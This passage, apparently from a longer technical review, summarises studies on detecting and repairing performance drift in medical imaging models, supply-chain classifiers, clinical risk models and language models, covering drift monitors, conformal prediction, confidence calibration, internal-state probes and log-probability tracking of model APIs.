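Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, replayed 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital. They trained a network on images from July to September 2019 to recognise nine findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Their monitor, MMC+, then worked as follows:

1. Describe each image in three ways: by its metadata (such as the type of machine), by its appearance, and by the network's nine outputs. A separate model trained on medical images turns the appearance into 1,024 numbers.
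2. For each description, measure the distance between the last 30 days and a reference period, October to December 2019.
3. Express each distance in standard deviations above its normal level in the reference period.
4. Average the three results, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds 10.

For example, if metadata, appearance and outputs are 15, 12 and 6 standard deviations above normal, the average is 11 and the alarm goes off.

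The threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a value of at least $T$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+T^2}$$

Setting this to 1% gives $T \approx 9.95$, which the researchers rounded to 10. If the quantity followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.3 would be enough. Their threshold is higher because they assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution, which is useful when nobody has seen a shock before.

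MMC+ was steady in January and February 2020 and rose rapidly in mid-March. Massachusetts had declared a state of emergency on 10 March. Merkow and colleagues count 27 daily windows after that date in which the score was still below the threshold, which puts the first alarm on 6 April, almost four weeks after the declaration. By then, nearly every image in the 30-day window came from after the declaration. In hindsight, a threshold of 10 separated the windows before and after 10 March at least as well as any other, so lowering it to get an earlier alarm would also have caused false alarms. A 15-day window reacts faster, but its results are less certain.

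The components for the images, the metadata and the network's outputs rose together, so the outputs, which contain the margins, gave no earlier warning than the other two. Merkow and colleagues did not report margins separately, so it is unclear whether the network became more or less confident.

They also measured how well the network ranked images for each finding. The table shows how often its AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its level in the reference period:

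| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ at 10 or above | Main change after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% | Large and lasting fall |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Improvement from May |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 90.7% | 38.5% | Slight improvement |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% | Slight improvement |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84.5% | 81.0% | Swings in both directions |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% | Swings in both directions |
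| Air around the lungs | 100% | 100% | Large swings, as before |

A high score meant that performance had probably changed, but often for the better. Merkow and colleagues call MMC+ a sensitive but not specific indicator of performance shifts. Its sensitivity is also limited, because performance for enlarged hearts stayed within its normal range only 71.1% of the time when the score was below 10, although they describe performance below that score as consistently within range.

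The metadata helped to explain the worst result. Radiographers usually take chest X-rays from back to front, but they often X-ray very ill patients from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. The share of front-to-back images rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020, and the network became worse at recognising enlarged hearts. A margin monitor might have raised an alarm, but it could not have identified the direction of the X-ray beam as a likely cause.

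### What averages hid in Mississauga

Kore, Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran a similar test on 239,235 chest X-rays from a group of three hospitals in Mississauga, near Toronto. They tracked their network's average AUROC for detecting 14 conditions and compared it with a monitor that applies MMD to both the images and the network's outputs.

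The average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, so an operator who watched only average performance would have concluded that nothing had happened. The monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, each with a delay. An operator would have learned from it that the images had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

In Boston, the network became worse at recognising enlarged hearts and better at recognising lung opacity. Such changes partly cancel out, which may be one reason an average can stay flat. Kore and colleagues found the same effect when they artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital. Average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual conditions changed more.

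AUROC can also miss failures, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients well while their predicted risks became less accurate. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk would then treat the wrong number of patients, even though the AUROC looked normal.

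Input monitors need a lot of data. With samples of 500 images, Kore and colleagues' monitor could not detect even large increases in the share of male patients. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase of 40%. The Boston hospital produced about 143 images a day, so collecting 4,000 would take four weeks. Sensitivity also varied with patients' age. The monitor raised an alarm after a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients aged 65 and over. This is a weakness because COVID-19 was most dangerous for older people. The researchers could not explain the difference.

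Large samples cause the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. When Merkow and colleagues applied the same kind of MMD test to the Boston images, it often raised alarms when there was no substantial shift. MMC+ avoids this by measuring the size of the change. The comparison comes from MMC+'s own developers. Four of them work for Microsoft, which has applied for a patent on related methods.

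In both cities, monitors of inputs and outputs detected the pandemic without labels, but neither study found that they did so before performance changed. In Boston, the scores for most findings began to move in mid-March, when MMC+ did. The hospital's radiologists wrote a report on each image, and the researchers used a language model to extract labels from these reports. A hospital with such a system could check performance on each finding directly. But Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make automatically extracted labels less accurate.

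### Repairing the monitor instead of the model

MMC+ stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021. A score that is always high can't be used to detect the next problem, so Merkow and colleagues tested resetting the reference period to October to December 2020. With the new reference period, the score was back in its normal range from January 2021.

The researchers write that resetting the monitor restores the model's stability, but the reset did not change the network, which was still worse at recognising enlarged hearts. A reset makes sense after someone has checked the model and repaired it if necessary, as the researchers recommend. Without that check, a lasting loss of performance becomes the monitor's new baseline. Neither X-ray study tested whether retraining would have helped.

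A hospital also has to decide whether a shift is permanent. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) compared patients from 2021 and 2023 with the data used to train a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Blood levels of lactate and albumin differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023. A model retrained only on patients from 2021 might have needed another repair two years later, while the original might have become suitable again.

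Different departments can also need different responses. In the Boston emergency room, the MMC+ score rose and stayed high. An outpatient operating room performed fewer X-rays, then none for 50 days. Its score showed no lasting shift afterwards, so retraining a model for that room on pandemic data would have been pointless.

The simplest response to a failing model is to switch it off. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, a widely used sepsis alert had to be taken out of service during the pandemic because it could not adapt to a changed patient population. The review mentions this in a single sentence and does not say whether a monitor or the staff noticed the problem. The case is therefore an example of repair by removal, but it provides no evidence for early warning or for confidence margins.

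### Company records and confident failures

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied a far more damaging shift using a company's supply-chain records. The eight tasks include predicting an order's payment terms, shipping conditions or sales office. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020 using gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

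Conformal prediction, set to a 90% rate, then turned the models' outputs into sets of answers. Lee calibrated these sets on records from February to July 2020 and tested them on later ones. The table shows how far coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, fell between the two periods. It also shows the change in the entropy of the predictions, which falls when a model becomes more confident:

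| Task | Importance of the top feature | Fall in coverage | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 77.1 points | −1.98 |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 71.6 points | −0.75 |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 18.5 points | +0.47 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 71.2 points | −1.27 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 0.1 points | +0.03 |
| Delivery terms, by item | 28.9% | 11.3 points | – |
| Plant | 23.9% | 10.6 points | +0.18 |
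| Delivery terms, by order | 23.7% | 8.5 points | +0.36 |

Three standard tests, including maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), detected a shift in all eight tasks. One trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time in every task. But the correlation between the strength of the detected shift and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. The tests detected a shift both for sales offices, where coverage barely fell, and for payment terms, where the prediction sets contained the right answer only 13.7% of the time.

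An operator who used confidence to decide which models to repair first would have chosen the wrong ones. Lee did not measure margins, but lower entropy usually means wider margins. Entropy fell in the three tasks with the largest losses, so an alarm for shrinking confidence would not have gone off. Entropy rose in the other tasks with results, so the alarm might have gone off for models that had lost little or nothing.

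The probable reason is that some models relied on the sales document number. Only about 2% of these numbers occurred in both the training and the test data. A decision tree has no separate branch for new numbers, so it sends them down existing ones, often the branch for the highest numbers in the training data, and gives that branch's usual answer with full confidence. The sales office model relied mainly on the sales organisation, and 61% of those values occurred in both periods.

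Document numbers change every year, even without a pandemic, so Lee repeated the experiment with models trained on 2018 data and tested on the second half of 2019. Coverage fell by at most 2 points, which supports the view that the events of 2020 mattered. But the calibration records also dated from the pandemic, and coverage was close to its target on other records from the same months. Coverage collapsed only after July, so the first shock alone can't explain the collapse.

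### Predicting which models will fail

Lee proposes a warning that is available before the new data arrive. It uses SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. If $\phi_j$ is the average size of feature $j$'s contribution and $\phi_1$ is the largest of these averages, the concentration is

$$C = \frac{\phi_1}{\sum_j \phi_j}$$

For example, $C$ is 50% for contributions of 5, 3 and 2. Lee treats models with a concentration above 40% as vulnerable, unless another important feature is likely to stay stable.

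A simplified version of Lee's theory shows why concentration should matter. Suppose a model's probability for each answer is a weighted average, in which the top feature has weight $C$ and the others together have weight $1-C$. After a shift, the top feature points to a wrong answer with full certainty, while the others still give the right answer a probability of 80%. If $C$ is 20%, the right answer gets 0.8 × 80% = 64%, so the model still chooses it. If $C$ is 50%, the right answer gets only 40%, and the model chooses the wrong answer, which gets at least 50%.

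Across the eight tasks, concentration had a correlation of 0.833 with the loss of coverage. Lee then added eight data sets from other fields, and the correlation was 0.853. This is weaker support than it seems, because four of the added sets involved no real shift. Of the four that did test Lee's rule, it was right about a model of forest types, which lost 81.8 points of coverage, and about two others that kept their coverage.

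The 40% concentration threshold failed on KDDCup99, a set of computer network attack records. The average concentration was 21.1%, well below the threshold, but coverage fell by an average of 15.9 points. The result depended heavily on chance in training. Coverage rose slightly in one run and fell by 73.5 points in another, and the most important feature also varied between runs. Lee recommends averaging the concentration over at least five runs and being cautious if the range of plausible values includes 40%. That would not have helped here, because even two standard deviations above the average is only 36.1%.

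The rule also works poorly for other kinds of models. The correlation was 0.30 for random forests, which average many independent trees, and 0.43 for neural networks. A network can fail because many features shift together, even if it doesn't depend too much on any one of them. MD3 had the same weakness when all the features shifted at once.

Repairs had mixed results. Retraining every quarter raised coverage for shipping conditions by 18.9 points. The p-value rose from 0.036 to 0.11 after correction for testing three tasks, so chance could explain the gain. The result also comes from a single training run, and most of the improvement came in the last two months of the test. Coverage for payment terms rose by 15.5 points, which was not significant either, and coverage for sales groups rose only from 0% to 2.2%.

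Another repair adjusted the size of the prediction sets as labels arrived. It raised coverage by between 47.5 and 71.8 percentage points in the three worst tasks, but mostly by making the sets too large to be useful. For sales groups, a set contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. A set of 340 candidates reflects the model's uncertainty, but a clerk can't use it to decide which group should handle an order.

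### A monitor that was already running

The fairest test of a monitor is a change that happens while it is in use. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider. Clalit uses a model with 48 features to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. The model was trained on 2018 data, and Clalit monitored its inputs after deployment.

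In mid-2023, the monitor detected a shift in lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood tests. An investigation found that the laboratories had switched to a new test kit in March. The model uses each patient's most recent LDH value, so the distribution kept changing gradually for 18 months as more patients had new tests.

The monitor used inputs rather than margins and raised the alarm within a few months. Performance labels would have taken much longer, because Clalit could not know the full outcome of a March 2023 prediction until March 2024, roughly nine months after the alarm. Someone other than the model's builders had planned the change, so telling the model's operators about the new kit in advance would have been faster still.

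The researchers ran the model on later data with and without a correction to the LDH values. After 18 months, the new kit would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Changes this small would hardly have registered on a margin monitor, and for most patients they did not need to be caught. The effect would have been larger if the model had relied more on LDH. Noori and colleagues do not report whether the correction made predictions more accurate, so the case is good evidence for detection but weaker evidence for the repair.

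Noori and colleagues found a more dangerous failure in records from an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model predicts circulatory failure partly from laboratory tests. Among patients who did suffer circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 18% when the last blood test was less than two hours old and 1% when it was more than 22 hours old. For a two-class model, these risks correspond to observed margins of about 1.5 and 4.6. With older tests, the model had less information and was wrong with a wider margin, so a margin monitor would have registered the change as an improvement.

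The developers had looked for this problem before deployment but found only a minor effect because they had left out cases with missing measurements. A simple check on the age of the last blood test would detect the problem without any model outputs.

Noori and colleagues also logged almost three million predictions of whether patients in New York would miss their appointments. During heat waves, storms and floods, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from a baseline of 0.646. Clinics learn on the day of the appointment whether each prediction was right, so they can measure such a failure almost at once, but by then patients have already missed their appointments. A weather forecast would give clinics more notice than any signal from the model.

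## Margins and self-repair in language models

The models in the pandemic cases chose from fixed lists of answers. A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, so every token has its own margin. One answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and there is no simple way to combine their margins into one for the whole answer.

### Token margins and answer margins

Some companies that run language models return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. These are enough to compute an observed margin, because softmax divides every token's term by the same total, which cancels out:

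$$\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

For "cat" and "fox" in the earlier example, the log-probabilities are −0.35 and −1.35, and their difference is again the margin of 1.

Margins work much as they do in an image classifier if the question has fixed options, such as A to D in an exam. The operator compares the logits of the four letters and ignores all other tokens. Free text is harder because one answer can have many wordings. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin with "Paris" (45%), "The" (40%) or "It" (10%). The logit margin between the first two is only 0.12, although all three beginnings may lead to the same correct answer. If the model began every reply with "The", the margin at the first token would be wide whether or not the answer was right.

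A common confidence measure for longer answers is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a sentence about a drug has ten tokens, and the token that gives the dose has a probability of 30% while the other nine have 99% each, the geometric mean is still 88%.

Self-consistency avoids the problem of wording by sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many agree with the first. For free text, a second model can check whether two answers imply each other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer.

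### Confidence across languages and subjects

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested these measures on two collections of maths problems and three of factual questions, using nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

They also tried to correct the token probabilities without labels. They asked the model each question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. Suppose 200 questions have token probabilities near 90%, and the two answers agree on 140 of them. The method then assigns a confidence of 70% to new answers with token probabilities near 90%. In a second version, they trained a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state, then corrected that prediction in the same way.

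The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. "Same" means the correction came from the collection used in the test, and "other" means it came from a different one. In the last column, the correction came from one group of languages and the test used another.

| Measure | Maths, same | Maths, other | Facts, same | Facts, other | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
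| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| Learned score, corrected | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

The correction worked reasonably well on new languages, but it made the token probabilities worse on new maths problems. The first and last measures hardly change between "same" and "other" because neither is fitted to earlier data. However, sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute.

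The uncorrected probabilities still show how confidence changes with the subject. Accuracy averaged about 84% on maths and 50% on factual questions, although three of the nine models were tested only on maths. Zollo and colleagues found the token probabilities consistently overconfident, so the gaps in the table imply an average confidence of roughly 95% on maths and 79% on facts. If users switched from maths to factual questions, confidence would fall by about 15 points and accuracy by 34. A monitor would probably detect the change, but subtracting the fall in confidence from the maths accuracy would give an estimate of 69%, well above the actual 50%.

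Token probabilities were also poor at identifying wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.836 for agreement among 100 samples. Using only the tokens of the final answer lowered the AUROC to 0.622. This may be because the written reasoning has usually already determined the answer, so the model copies it with high confidence whether or not the reasoning was sound.

An operator can repeat the correction after a shift, since it requires only new questions and two answers to each. But the correction matches confidence to agreement between answers rather than to accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will get high confidence.

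### Correct answers in the internal state

A model's internal state sometimes contains the right answer even though its output is wrong. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simple memory task. Each prompt lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "pilot: repair" and "nurse: translate", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns, such as "The task for nurse is:". Every trial used new pairs, so a model could not rely on facts learned in training.

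They fitted a probe, like the activation probes for robots, to predict the correct action word from the model's internal state at the end of the question. Of the 600 trials in each run, they used a third to fit the probe, a third to choose its layer, and a third to test it.

Across 14 models, the probe, which reads a model's internal state, found the right word in about 32% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight listed words. The best result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. In another test, the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. In the models where the probe worked well, its answer usually changed to match, so it was not just picking any word from the list. Still, the probe was wrong on most of the models' failures.

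Ravulapalli and colleagues turned the probe into an error detector by comparing its answer with the model's. The score is the probe's confidence if the two agree and minus that confidence if they disagree. For example, a probe that is 80% confident in a different word gives a score of −0.8. These were the average gains in AUROC over other signals in 16 models:

| Compared with | Gain from the disagreement score | 95% interval |
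|---|---|---|
| Observed margin | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 samples | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

All the signals were tested on the same trials, so the first and last rows imply that entropy beat the margin by about 0.054. Entropy uses the probabilities of all 25 possible action words, while the margin uses only the top two. An operator who can see the model's probabilities could therefore get most of the benefit without a probe. The useful part of the probe was the disagreement, since its confidence alone was no better than the margin.

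The researchers then froze the probes of six models and changed the task by using new words, new distracting text or a different amount of distracting text. The disagreement score beat the margin in all six models under each of these three shifts, by 0.100 on average. When the researchers combined two shifts, the average gain fell to about 0.074, and the disagreement score did worse than the margin in one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. It was worse by 0.081 with new words and new distracting text, and by 0.149 with a different amount of new distracting text. This model had also shown the smallest gain over the margin before any shift, at 0.018.

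These shifts are mild compared with a shock, because the task stayed the same and the researchers designed every change. The results also give only the difference between two signals, so they don't show how well either one worked after the shift.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

The same disagreement can trigger a repair. For each action word, Ravulapalli and colleagues averaged the internal states from training trials in which that word was the right answer. If the probe and the output disagree on a new trial, the repair changes the internal state $h$ to

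$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{output}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{output}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{probe}}$ is the average state for the probe's word and $\mu_{\text{output}}$ is the average for the model's word. In the main tests, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the change is half as long as $h$. The model then runs its remaining layers again. If the probe and the output agree, $h$ stays the same.

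Unlike retraining, this repair needs no lead time, because the alarm goes off before the model has delivered its answer and correcting the answer takes only part of another run. But it requires access to the model's internal state and a probe trained beforehand on labelled examples of the task.

The repair tests used six pairs and 256 tokens of text resembling computer code. As controls, the researchers also moved the state by the same distance in a random direction, and towards the right answer instead of the probe's. The last three columns show the share of wrong answers that each version corrected:

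| Model | Accuracy before and after | Right answers kept | Probe's answer | Random direction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% → 75.2% | 93% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% → 69.3% | 79% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% → 76.0% | 89% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% → 47.2% | 79% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% → 41.5% | 64% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
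| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% → 28.7% | 86% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% → 90.7% | 97% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% → 89.7% | 94% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. Three models account for most of the gain, and the other five gained an average of 5.5 points. The random direction corrected far fewer answers, so the gains came from the probe's information, not from the disturbance.

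The share of right answers that the repair preserves matters most for models that already work well. Qwen2.5-14B got about 11 of every 100 trials wrong. The repair corrected about six of these but spoiled about five of the 89 right answers, so an operator would gain almost no accuracy and get a new set of errors.

The control that steers towards the right answer helps to explain the weaker results. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it corrected 94% of the errors, so the probe limited the repair. For DeepSeek-Coder it corrected only 18%, so even a perfect probe would not have helped much at that layer. Inserting the probe's answer into the prompt before the question did help DeepSeek-Coder, raising its accuracy on the original eight-pair task from 27.9% to 68.7%. The same repair lowered OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 5.3 points from an already high 94.1%.

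The method seems fragile. A second implementation, which used the same layer and strength for every model, corrected at most 18.9% of errors on four small models from outside the Pythia family. The probe also did little better than chance when a later instruction in the prompt replaced an earlier pair. This resembles concept shift, since the right answer changes while the noun stays the same. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite studies by Roy and colleagues and by Basu and colleagues in which similar interventions failed to correct invented facts and errors in a clinical task. Their own task has one-word answers and artificial prompts, so their results don't show whether the repair would work on ordinary text.

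### Damaged neurons in medical models

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, deliberately damaged language models and measured both accuracy and the signed margin between the right exam option and the strongest wrong one. A neuron in their study is a column of weights that writes into the model's internal state. They "crushed" neurons rather than switching them off, giving all the weights in a column the same size while keeping their signs. For example, weights of 0.1, −0.5 and 0.9 become 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.

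They first searched six medical models for the neurons whose crushing most reduced the margin on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They then crushed up to 32 of these at once. The table shows the share of the average margin lost, calculated from their figures, and the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | 1 neuron | 8 neurons | 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.2%, −1.7 | 2.3%, −2.0 | 9.2%, −5.7 |
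| BioMed-L3 | 1.5%, −1.0 | 7.6%, −4.0 | 11.3%, −7.0 |
| AlphaMed-8B | 2.8%, −3.0 | 6.1%, −4.0 | 11.6%, −8.7 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 2.8%, +0.3 | 6.6%, −1.3 | 12.8%, −8.0 |
| Meditron | 1.2%, +1.3 | 6.6%, −1.7 | 13.1%, −6.7 |
| AFM-OpenMed | 0.8%, 0.0 | 4.0%, −1.0 | 9.9%, −6.0 |

The last three models partly show the pattern an early warning requires. With eight crushed neurons, they had lost 4% to 7% of their margin but less than two points of accuracy. The first three did not show this pattern. MedGemma lost 1.7 points of accuracy when its margin had hardly moved. That is only five of the 300 questions, so chance may explain some of these differences.

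Even in the favourable cases, an operator would have to notice a fall of a few percent in the average margin. In the earlier example with a normal distribution, the margin could shrink by a third while accuracy fell by about two points, but that model started at 99.9% accuracy, while these start at between 51% and 73% on MedQA. In the normal-distribution model, an accuracy of 62% corresponds to a mean signed margin of 0.31, and a fall of just 0.15 in that mean lowers accuracy by almost six points. The same fall from a mean of 3 would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, because far fewer answers are borderline.

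The measurements also don't clearly favour either signal. Shreyas and colleagues measured margins only on questions that the undamaged model answered correctly, but measured accuracy on all questions. They also compared the right answer with the same wrong option throughout, so the true margin may have fallen further if another wrong option overtook that one. The damage increased with the number of neurons, not over time, so lead time can't be measured.

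Damage to neurons differs from a shift in inputs because the questions stay the same while the model changes. The researchers also chose the neurons for their effect on one exam, MedQA. When they replaced the outputs of all the chosen neurons in AlphaMed-8B with average values, accuracy fell by 28.4 points on MedQA but didn't fall on two other medical question sets. There is no reason to expect a shift in inputs to target the neurons that matter for one exam. Restoring the original weights also repairs a damaged model but doesn't help with unfamiliar questions.

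Damage is also easier to check for. The operator can repeat questions whose answers are known, without waiting for labels. Any lasting change in the results must come from the model or the system that runs it.

### Tracking log-probabilities on a fixed prompt

Customers face this problem when a language model company changes a model without telling them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect such changes by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" as a prompt. Each time, they request one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

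The log-probabilities vary slightly even if the model stays the same, because the result depends on the hardware and on other customers' requests. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several replies and compares two periods:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in one period and −0.5, −1.2 and −3.2 in the next. The averages differ by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so $S$ is 0.2. To find out whether chance could explain this, the method shuffles the replies between the two periods many times and counts how often $S$ is at least as large. The margin between the top two tokens fell from 1.1 to 0.7, but $S$ would be the same if each average had moved the other way and the margin had risen.

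Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or removing some weights. Their method distinguished altered from original models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost \$0.14 a year instead of \$332. The method could detect a single step of ordinary further training, but was worse at detecting low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less.

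They then monitored 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months. Hourly checks amounted to about 375,000 tests, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised around 3,700 false alarms. The researchers therefore flagged a change only when $S$ exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No company confirmed any of them. Two companies did not reply, and two others said they could not share details.

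A change in $S$ therefore means the model or the system around it has probably changed. It does not show what changed or whether the answers got worse, and it can't detect a shift in users' questions, because the prompt is always "x". Other work on monitoring these services also checks the model rather than users' questions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a model's parameters have changed since an earlier date. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's replies with those of a local copy of the model it claims to run. The test's prompts resemble ordinary ones so that a dishonest company can't recognise them and answer with the genuine model.

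A fixed prompt such as "x" can still help an operator interpret a margin alarm. If margins on users' questions shrink while the log-probabilities for the fixed prompt stay steady, the questions have probably changed. If both change on the same day, the company has probably changed the model, and the old margin baseline may no longer apply. In either case, the operator needs questions with known answers to check whether accuracy has fallen. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned log-probabilities, so neither comparison is possible in this form for most of the others.
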